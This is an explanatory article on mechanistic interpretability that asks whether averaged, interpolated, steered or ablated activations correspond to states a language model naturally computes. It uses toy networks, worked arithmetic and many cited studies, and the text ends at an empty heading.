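# Do averaged or interpolated activations correspond to anything a model computes?

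## What it means for an internal state to be natural

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Observing those numbers can only reveal so much, so researchers also change them. For example, they might run a language model on a thousand prompts, record its internal state on each, and insert the average of those states into the model while it processes another prompt. The model may never have been in that averaged state before.

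If a model has never produced an averaged activation while processing ordinary text, its response to that activation may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. But a model can be "in that state" in several senses, and how much it matters whether the model has been in it depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in *d*-dimensional space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from and adding to a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. After any layer, the residual stream is the starting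 vector plus everything the layers have added so far. According to the paper, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

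An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position, though in some experiments the word refers to the output of a single component. An activation is natural if the model produces it by running on an input with nothing inside the model altered.

In most recent models, including those that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) analyses, each layer reads a normalised copy of the raw vector. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks the older method, LayerNorm, into three steps: subtract the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, rescale the result to length 1, then multiply by √*d*. The newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Both methods give every vector length √*d*, apart from a small adjustment that the model learned in training.

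Two activations that point the same way give the next layer practically the same input, even if their lengths differ. Length still matters because the layer adds its output to the original vector, not to the rescaled copy it reads. An addition of a given size changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. When Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, the activations grew longer from layer to layer, so an edit of fixed size is larger relative to the activation early in the model than late.

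### Changing a state in mid-run

A model runs as a sequence of arithmetic steps, so a researcher can pause it after, for example, layer 12, overwrite the vector at one position, and then run the remaining layers. Most of these edits use one of five operations.

Averaging takes the mean, or centroid, of a set of activations, on the assumption that the mean keeps what they have in common. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. If the model then loses an ability, researchers infer that it needed the component for that ability. Steering adds a fixed vector, often the difference between two centroids, and researchers treat a change in behaviour as evidence that the vector's direction represents a concept such as refusal. Interpolation takes a point on a path between two activations, usually a straight line. A smooth change in output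 along the path suggests that the model represents the concept as a continuum. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the matching part from another run. If the output follows the other run, the patched part presumably carried the relevant information.

Experiments freely combine averaging, interpolation and steering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses all three to check that the geometry of activations affects behaviour. It sorts activations from Llama-3.1-8B into bins by a quantity such as temperature and averages each bin to get a centroid. It then picks points on the straight lines between neighbouring centroids and adds the corresponding offsets to the activation of one base prompt. Patching uses only values from real runs, but *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the standard warning that even a patching result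 is only evidence of causal contribution under a particular setup, not a full account of the model's algorithm.

### Three questions in one

To ask whether an altered state "corresponds to anything" is to run three questions together.

In one sense, a state is natural if it is reachable, meaning that at least one possible input produces it exactly. There are only finitely many prompts, because the vocabulary and the length of text a model accepts are both finite. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one over the model's random initial weights, no two prompts share the same activation at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Each prompt therefore has its own isolated point. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*,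 call the rest of the space "holes" and prove that steering almost surely lands in one. But it takes very little to make a state unreachable, and changing a natural activation in its seventh decimal place would probably be enough.

A state can also be natural in the sense of being typical. The natural distribution is how natural activations for a stated set of inputs are spread over the space of possible vectors, and a state is off-distribution if it lies where natural activations are absent or very rare. A prompt of random characters produces an activation that is reachable but may be nothing like those from ordinary prose. Researchers often check typicality with a couple of summary numbers. For instance, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations with the originals, using natural variation over 3,000 trials as the reference. The cosine similarity (1 means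 the same direction) stayed above 0.99, against a natural range of 0.997 to 1.000, and the ratio of lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, against a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The lengths are within the natural range, but the directions may not be, since a similarity just above 0.99 would fall below it. Neither number would detect an activation that combined two features never found together.

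The remaining question is whether the later layers process the state as they process natural activations. This is separate from typicality, which concerns only where the vector lies.

A toy network from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, is small enough to show by hand that the answers can differ. Its activations have four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and feed three units:

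- unit 1 outputs 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 outputs *x*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄

Any unit whose result is negative outputs zero instead. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means "class A". Only four natural activations exist: [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0] for class A, and [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1] for class B. The table shows what the network computes from one natural activation and three artificial ones.

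| State | Reachable? | Distance to nearest natural state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0], natural class A | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| [1, 0, 1.001, 0], tiny nudge | no | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| [1, 0, 5, 0], third number far too large | no | 4 | 0.25 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], average of the two class-A states | no | 0.71 | 0 |

The nudged state is unreachable, but that shouldn't matter. The state with the 5 in it is very atypical, yet the network handles it exactly as it handles the natural one, because a larger *x*₃ only pushes unit 3 further below zero. The average looks like the most plausible of the three, but it gets a score of zero. Each class-A state switches on a different unit, and halfway between them neither unit has enough input to fire, so the network doesn't classify the centroid of class A as class A.

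Something similar happens in full-sized models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew synthetic activations at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Natural activations generally grow a little longer as they pass through a block of layers, but the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layers where this difference was clearest, growth alone was enough to distinguish the two kinds almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 across three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, though, their growth approached the natural rate. So whether a model processes an activation as it would a natural one can vary from layer to layer.

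### The activation manifold

There are only finitely many natural points and much of the space is empty, so researchers need a way to judge whether a new point is in the right region. They usually picture an activation manifold, a curved, lower-dimensional region near which natural activations are thought to lie. The standard analogy is a crumpled sheet of paper in a room, which is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional space.

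There is good evidence for some such structure. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted activations from the small model GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century and found a single winding curve. Position along the curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99. In Mistral 7B, activations for days of the week and for months form bent loops. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that hidden states as a whole form a structure of about 15 to 22 dimensions inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

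If natural activations do lie on curves and loops, their average can fall off the curve or loop. For example, the average of the activations for the twelve months lies inside the loop they form, where no month's activation lies.

But the manifold is fitted to the activations, and its shape depends on choices made in the fitting. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gathers activations from all the prompts for a task, keeps the 64 directions in which they vary most, and fits a smooth curve through the points, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. Changing the prompts or the number of directions changes the manifold. No weekday falls between Monday and Tuesday, so that stretch of the curve comes from the fitting.

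A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole distribution of activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on one billion activations from web text. They describe its samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, and on a two-dimensional plot they are. However, on a statistical measure of distance between sets, the samples were close to real activations but measurably different. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 2.60 between two batches of real activations and 5.93 between generated and real ones. This comparison also covers only web text. A state that is rare on web pages might be routine in a long debugging session, so whether a state is natural depends on which inputs are considered.

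The region may not be a manifold in the mathematical sense, which requires the same number of dimensions everywhere. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface, that count should grow with distance at a steady rate set by the surface's dimension. In all four models they tested, the rate changed abruptly around some tokens, and the dimension varied from place to place. They tested only the starting vectors, before any layer has acted, so the result doesn't show whether activations in the middle layers form a manifold. Still, it is a reason to treat "on the manifold" as a useful approximation.

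### Explaining a model and controlling it

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, gives two purposes for interventions, testing causal hypotheses and controlling behaviour. Unnatural states are a much bigger problem for testing hypotheses than for controlling behaviour.

An engineer who only wants to control a model's output, for example to make it more cheerful, can add a vector and read the results. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, whether or not the person's own nerves would ever have sent that signal. Departing from the natural distribution still has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues found that strong steering made text less fluent, in one case reducing it to the same few words over and over, and that moving the altered activations back towards the natural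 distribution recovered some of the fluency. But the engineer can see such drawbacks in the output and weigh them against the benefit.

Explanation is harder because the expected output doesn't show that an intervention used the model's normal mechanism. A programmer with a debugger can set a variable to a value the program never gives it and trigger code that never runs in normal use. That code is real, but it doesn't explain what the program normally does. Grant and colleagues point out that causal interventions rely on the altered states being realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. An unrealistic state may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output under an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies interventions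 that produce the expected answer through such pathways. Whether an unrealistic state is a problem depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that an intervention can control a model's output without explaining how the model normally produces it. They gave a Llama model a prompt containing ten English words with Spanish translations, and then the same prompt with the translations shuffled so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then patched the final-token activation from the correct run into the shuffled run. Patching at one layer and every later layer restored the right answer on all 64 test prompts, but patching at the first of those layers alone had almost no effect. A steering vector made by averaging, added at that same layer, recovered 82% of the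 full effect, but it was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two runs. When scaled down to that natural length, it also had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense, where the steering vector was 77 times the natural length.

The oversized vector succeeds in making the model produce Spanish, but it is weak evidence of how the model itself represents "translate into Spanish". The failed transplant is also inconclusive. Although the patched vector was natural, the earlier token positions still held activations from the shuffled prompt, and later layers continued to use them. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

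In the same study, an artificial state does support an explanation. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a puzzle in which each move updates a hidden bit. They then flipped the bit inside the model by adding a difference between averaged activations, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, against about 2% for control edits elsewhere in the activation. An edit that merely pushed the model towards some answer shouldn't make its output depend on the next move. Patching in a real activation from a run where the bit had the other value worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on averaging.

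## What averaging does to activations

In the hidden-bit experiment by Shih and colleagues, a difference between averages worked as well as a real activation, but averages are not always such good substitutes. An average is usually a shorter vector than the activations that went into it and holds a different mix of information, so the next layer may respond to it differently than to any of them. How much this matters depends largely on how similar the activations were.

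### Why averages are short

You can write each activation from a set of prompts as *m* + *r*, where *m* is the part the activations all share and *r* varies from prompt to prompt, averaging to zero over many prompts. If the prompts are all in French, *m* includes whatever the model uses to represent French. It also includes everything else the prompts have in common, such as their format, and a component present in nearly all of the model's activations, whatever the text.

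The average of *N* activations is *m* plus the average of the *N* remainders. If *R* is the sum of the remainders, the squared length of the average is

|*m* + *R*/*N*|² = |*m*|² + (2/*N*) *m*·*R* + |*R*|²/*N*²

The middle term is zero on average, because *R* is. Multiplying out |*R*|² gives *N* terms like |*r*₁|², whose mean we can call *S*, and many cross terms like *r*₁·*r*₂, which average to zero if the remainders are independent. So |*R*|² is about *NS*, and

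squared length of the average ≈ |*m*|² + *S*/*N*

Suppose the shared part has length 6 and the remainders have length 8, so *S* is 64. A single activation then has a typical length of √(36 + 64) = 10. The average of 100 activations has length about √(36 + 0.64) = 6.05. Adding more prompts hardly shortens the average, because its length can't fall below 6.

Most models normalise activations before each layer processes them, which restores the average's length but not the information lost in averaging. In a model with 100-dimensional activations, for example, normalisation rescales every vector to length √100 = 10. A single activation goes into the next layer with a shared part of length 6 and a remainder of length 8 (the two are at right angles, so their squares add up to 10²). For the average, rescaling multiplies everything by about 1.65, which gives a shared part of 9.9 and a remainder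 of 1.3. The shared part has gone from 60% of the vector's length to 99%, so the layer receives a vector of ordinary length with almost nothing in it that is specific to any one prompt.

Real remainders are rarely independent. Tokens from the same paragraph share a topic, for instance, so the topic effectively becomes part of *m*. Averaging their activations preserves it, and the average shrinks less than the formula predicts.

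Subtracting one average from another removes what the two sets have in common, which is the purpose of the subtraction, but the remainders left by averaging don't cancel. Their combined squared length is about 2*S*/*N*. With 100 prompts on each side and *S* at 64, that is 1.28, or a length of about 1.1. So two sets of prompts with no real difference between them would still produce a difference vector of about that length by chance.

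### The output at an average

Averaging a layer's inputs can give a different result from averaging its outputs, because layers do more than multiply by fixed weights and add. For example, a layer might have two units that each read a different number from the state and output the amount by which it exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. The state (2, 0) produces the output (0.5, 0), and the state (0, 2) produces (0, 0.5), so the average of the outputs is (0.25, 0.25). But the average of the states is (1, 1), which switches on neither unit. The class-A centroid in Grant and colleagues' toy network failed for the same reason.

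In a layer like this one, averaging cannot do the reverse and switch on a unit that none of the original activations switched on. Each unit is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum *z* = *w*·*x* + *b* and outputs *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because *z* is a weighted sum plus a constant, its value at the average activation is the average of its values at the original activations. If the unit is off for all of them, those values are all zero or negative, so their average is too, and the unit stays off.

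This is a case of a more general fact. ReLU is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It follows that a unit's output at an average is never higher than the average of its outputs. Averaging can weaken or silence units in the next layer, but it can't wake one that was silent on every member. (A unit that fires on just one member may still fire at the average. Values of −1, −1 and 5 average to 1.)

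By the same reasoning, if a unit is active on every member, its output at the average is exactly the average of its outputs. Averaging causes errors only in units that are active on some members and inactive on others.

In most language models, averaging two activations can make a unit fire even if it fires on neither of them, partly because of normalisation. In the 100-dimensional model above, two activations might start with [6, 8] and [6, −8] and have zeros everywhere else. Both have length 10, so normalisation doesn't change them. Their average starts with [6, 0], which normalisation scales up to [10, 0]. A unit that fires when the first number exceeds 8 would therefore fire on the average but on neither of the original activations.

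Many models also use activation functions that are not convex. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs and then returns toward zero. If a GELU unit's inputs on four activations are 0, 0, 0 and −4, its outputs are all zero to three decimal places, but at the average input, −1, its output is −0.16. Llama models use gated units, which apply a function called SiLU to one number and multiply the result by another. A gated unit with inputs (2, 0) or (0, 2) outputs zero because one factor is zero, but at the average of those inputs, (1, 1), it outputs 0.73.

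Even with plain ReLU units and no normalisation, the guarantee holds for only one layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer applies a ReLU to 0.3 minus the outputs of the two threshold units. On either original state, one threshold unit outputs 0.5, so the later unit outputs zero. At the average, both threshold units output zero, so the later unit outputs 0.3.

| State | Two threshold units | Unit in the following layer | Gated unit |
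|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |

Averaging two activations can give a different result from averaging their predictions, even at the model's last step, where a function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose one activation gives a word a 99% chance against a single alternative and another gives it 50%. The average of the predictions is 74.5%. Averaging the scores instead gives about 91%, because it takes the geometric mean of the odds, and the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 1 is about 10 to 1.

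### Where averages work

Averages should be safest when the activations form a tight cluster. If the cluster is so small that no unit's threshold runs through it, a ReLU layer applies the same linear function to every activation in it, so the output at the average equals the average of the outputs. For smooth functions, the difference between the two is roughly proportional to the variance, so halving the cluster's spread cuts the difference to about a quarter.

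There is some evidence for this from steering vectors built as differences between two averages. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tried to predict how well such vectors would work in six models on 38 datasets. Their best predictor, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steering success, was the squared length of the difference between the two averages, divided by the sum of the two sets' *S*. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the same ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched that direction. So the averages seem to work when they recover the right direction, and they recover it when the activations within each set are close together compared with the gap between the sets. The results for real models are correlations from multiple-choice questions, though, and something else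 could be driving both the ratio and steering success.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a Llama 2 chat model across 36 behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of prompts pointed in roughly the same direction as their average. In the formula above, this agreement is the fraction of each vector's length that belongs to the shared part, which was 60% in the worked example.

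#### Function vectors

The best-known averages that work come from experiments on in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a crude test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They gave it lists of words paired with their opposites, averaged the activations at the last token, and added the average to the model's activation as it read a new word with no examples. When they added the average at one particular layer, the model produced the new word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

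To find the components responsible, they averaged the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) over prompts that demonstrated a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads, out of 448, that raised that probability most.

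With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks. Adding the average activation of the whole layer raised this to 9.5%, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%. In the largest model tested, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so GPT-J with the function vector still failed on about two-fifths of the questions it could answer with examples.

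The shared component may partly explain why ten heads do so much better than the whole layer. In the worked example, adding a whole-layer average to a natural activation doubles the shared part from 6 to 12 and leaves the remainder at 8. Normalisation then reduces the remainder to 5.5, so the next layer gets a weaker signal about the word it is supposed to work on. A sum over a few well-chosen heads contains less that is irrelevant to the task. But the whole-layer average clearly contains information about the task, since it does much better on prompts with shuffled answers, where it raises accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%.

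Function vectors also work in contexts unlike the ones they were extracted from. Todd and colleagues added the function vector for opposites to ordinary sentences, such as one beginning "When I think of the word", and GPT-J produced the opposite in 46% to 68% of cases, compared with less than 3% without the vector. Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow instead of directly promoting an answer. The later layers can use the averaged vector, but they never receive it alone, because it is added to a natural activation that still supplies the word to be transformed.

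Several follow-ups build on this method. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads in the same way, averaging over 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) averages over written instructions instead of examples. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but did worse than example-based vectors on shuffled prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) takes a head's average output on a task's prompts and subtracts the output expected from that head at the same token in general text, leaving the part specific to the task.

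Hendel, Geva and Globerson found what they called task vectors at about the same time as Todd and colleagues' work. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that these vectors come from the model's hidden state rather than the outputs of selected heads, but that researchers insert them in much the same way.

#### Activations that encode probabilities

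An average can also be meaningful in itself. For example, a model's activation might encode a probability for each of three hidden situations the model could be in. If one text produces an activation that encodes the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another text produces one that encodes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the average of the two activations should encode (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). These probabilities still add up to 1, and they are the right beliefs for someone who knows that one of the two texts came before, with equal probability, but not which one.

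Averaging activations works only if the encoding is linear. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found a linear encoding in small transformers. They generated training data from a process that moves randomly between three hidden states and produces a letter at each step. For any sequence of letters, they could calculate what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state. They found a linear formula that closely recovered those beliefs from the model's 64-dimensional activations. When they fitted the formula on 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the structure disappeared.

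For the ideal observer, the probability of the next letter is also linear in the beliefs, so the prediction at the average of two beliefs is the average of their predictions. Once the letter arrives, the updated beliefs no longer average in this way. Suppose the first belief gave that letter a 90% chance and the second gave it 10%. An observer who started halfway between them and reasons correctly will now put 90% of the weight on the updated first belief, whereas averaging the two beliefs after the update would put only 50% on it.

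But a valid belief may be one that the model never reaches. The beliefs in this process form a fractal, a pattern with gaps at every scale, and an average can fall into a gap. Another process that Shai and colleagues tested has only 36 possible beliefs, so almost any weighted mixture of two of them matches none of the 36. A linear formula fitted to natural activations shows where the beliefs lie, but not whether later layers would handle a point in a gap as an ideal observer would.

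It is also unclear how far this extends to large models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched one such model for similar structures and found a single candidate for which both prediction and intervention supported the interpretation. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread. With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for different means lay along a curve. They then took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the vector from the centroid for 300 to the centroid for 700. The mean of the predictions moved to 500, as intended, but their spread was much too large.

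If the aim was a bell curve centred on 500, the average failed. But someone who thinks the mean is equally likely to be 300 or 700 should also make spread-out predictions, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Sarfati and colleagues also found that when the numbers in a list switched from one source to the other, the model's own predictions spread out widely before settling down. So the altered state might be closer to genuine uncertainty than to an error. One way to tell would be to check whether the predictions have two peaks, as a mixture of the two distributions would.

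### Reading averages with tools made for single activations

Researchers also try to find out what an average contains by feeding it to tools that interpret activations. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a strength that is zero or positive. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. But researchers usually train SAEs on single, natural activations rather than averages.

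In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) ran a Qwen model on recorded chatbot conversations and averaged its activations over each turn. An ordinary SAE had a relative error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on the averages, which they take as a sign that the averages are well off-distribution. Some of that gap may arise because they divide the squared error by the squared length of the vector, and averages are shorter. In the worked example above, an SAE that made errors of the same absolute size on both would go from a relative error of 0.162 to about 0.44.

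An SAE trained on the averages had an error of only 0.097 on them, so the averages have a clear structure of their own. But its error on single tokens was 1.799, which is worse than the score of 1 for an SAE that always outputs zero. Its features also differed from those of the ordinary SAE. In one recorded conversation, the chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE gave features for digits and arithmetic on that turn, while the one trained on averages gave a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

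In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a Claude model acting as judge preferred the features from averages to the ordinary features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to pick out the right turn from a set of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the features from averages and 95% with the ordinary ones. This trade-off is what you would expect if averaging keeps what a turn's tokens share and removes the rest.

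Differences between averages cause worse problems. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in the model Gemma 2 2B. They gave an SAE this vector and then a vector of zeros. The two readings were almost identical, so the strongest features reflected the SAE's own settings rather than corrigibility. The strongest feature, number 4888, had a strength of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the next had 36.34 and 35.94.

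Feature 4888 activates on the steering vector because subtracting one average activation from another removes a component that natural activations share. Whatever the text, natural activations in this model are strongly negative in the feature's direction, and the SAE learns to add a constant of about 86 to compensate. On an ordinary activation the two roughly cancel and the feature stays off. The SAE still adds its constant when given the steering vector, but the negative component that would cancel it is gone. Making the vector longer doesn't restore that component.

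Mayne and colleagues also found that SAEs misrepresent differences, because a difference can contain less of a feature but an SAE can't give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, whose activations are subtracted, and the SAE can only give those features a strength of zero. It can also give a positive strength to features that aren't involved. One feature was active mainly on the negative prompts, and another, rarely active on either kind, points in nearly the opposite direction. The SAE therefore represented a decrease in the first as an increase in the second.

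They suggest running the SAE on each natural activation first, then subtracting the results. This keeps every input on-distribution and allows negative values, but each difference includes the SAE's errors on both activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train an SAE directly on differences between matched pairs of activations. They don't centre the data, and they omit the constant that an SAE normally adds to its reconstruction, so each vector becomes a sum of learned directions only. In a vector for unsafe behaviour, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour as expected.

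*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them. The oracle's code rescales each inserted activation to match the length of the activation already at that position. This hides the shortening caused by averaging, but it can't restore the information that averaging removed. It also scales up tiny difference vectors, even those that contain only noise, like the vector of length 1.1 above. The oracle may still give a fluent answer about such a vector. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' known problems.

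*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced autoencoders in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction serves as a check on the description, and is scored so that a perfect reconstruction gets 1 and always guessing the average activation gets 0. The average is thus the baseline for knowing nothing about the particular input. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, although their descriptions sometimes included false details.

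These tools work on some artificial vectors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested them on word analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen". They combined the activations for three words and checked whether the description included the fourth. Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions included it, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even among analogies where the activation for "woman", or its equivalent, never led to the fourth word by itself, the combination did so in 77% to 82% of descriptions, so the fourth word was not just an association with one of the others.

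Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of the part they share, as in a natural activation. Subtracting one activation from another leaves none, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the likely reason that differences are off-distribution for the tool. They tested differences on models altered to conceal a secret word, subtracting the original model's activation from the altered model's on the same prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the tool's descriptions mentioned the secret word 9.2% of the time. Further training on differences raised this to 35.8% for secret words absent from the training data. For Gemma-3-12B, the same training raised the rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

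## Replacing a component's output with a constant

Researchers also use averages in ablation, where they replace a component's output with an average. An attention head's output is one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, which later layers use, so removing the head without a replacement is the same as adding zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

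The damage from an ablation depends on the replacement as well as on the component. A large drop in performance could mean that the model needed the component's information, or that the replacement disrupted the later layers. A small drop is ambiguous too, since later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

### Five kinds of replacement

As with other activations, you can write a head's output on a prompt *x* as *h*(*x*) = *m* + *r*(*x*), where *m* is its mean over a set of prompts and *r*(*x*) is its deviation from that mean on *x*. In the table, E is the average over prompts, and *D*(*a*, *x*) is how much the model's predictions on *x* change when a researcher fixes the head's output at *a*.

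| Method | Replacement for *h*(*x*) | What remains of *m* + *r*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing |
| Mean ablation | *m* = E[*h*(*X*)] | *m* |
| Resample ablation | *h*(*x*′), with *x*′ a random prompt from the same set | *m* + *r*(*x*′) |
| Counterfactual ablation | *h*(π(*x*)), with π(*x*) a chosen partner of *x* | *m* + *r*(π(*x*)) |
| Optimal ablation | *a*\*, the constant *a* that minimises E[*D*(*a*, *X*)] | a constant, usually not *m* |

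Mean ablation removes only the part of a component's output that varies between prompts, while zero ablation also removes the constant part. Suppose a head outputs 6 on half of its prompts and 4 on the rest. Mean ablation replaces both values with 5, changing each by 1. Zero ablation changes them by 6 and 4, and if the next layer's thresholds are set for a contribution of about 5, most of the resulting damage may be unrelated to the difference between 4 and 6.

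The constant part depends on which prompts are averaged. If every prompt calls for a person's name as the next word, *m* includes whatever the head does to make the model produce a name, and mean ablation leaves that in place. The mean can also retain prompt-specific information that ablation is meant to remove. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) computes a separate mean for each token position but pools the late positions. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so a separate mean there would be that prompt's own activation.

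In counterfactual ablation, the partner is usually a near-copy of the prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the partner might be the same sentence with three different names. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the prompt and can carry information about it. The other four methods are total ablations, in which the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt.

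### A head with only two outputs

A small example shows how much the replacement can matter. Suppose a head writes a number *h*, which is +1 on half of its prompts and −1 on the other half. The next layer gives word A a score of *h*, word B a score of −*h*, and word C a constant score of −10. Softmax turns these scores into an 88% chance of A when *h* is +1 and an 88% chance of B when *h* is −1.

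The head's mean output is 0, a value it never produces, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. With the head's output fixed at 0, the model gives A and B a 50% chance each, which is a sensible prediction without the head's information.

A second network is the same except for one extra unit, which outputs 1 − |*h*|, or zero if that is negative. The unit raises C's score by 20 times its output. Since the head only writes +1 or −1, the unit is always off, and the two networks make identical predictions on every prompt. But setting *h* to 0 activates this hidden pathway. The unit then outputs 1, which raises C's score to 10, and the network predicts C with near certainty.

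The damage in the next table is the average KL divergence from the normal predictions, which is zero when nothing has changed.

| Method | What the next layer receives | Damage, first network | Damage, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 0 | 0.33 | 9.6 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Counterfactual, with a partner that always flips the sign | the opposite of the true value | 1.52 | 1.52 |
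| Optimal | 0 in the first network, about 0.64 or −0.64 in the second | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The mean is the best possible constant for the first network but a very poor one for the second, and a researcher could not determine which network they have by testing it on natural inputs.

### The best guess and the unfamiliar signal

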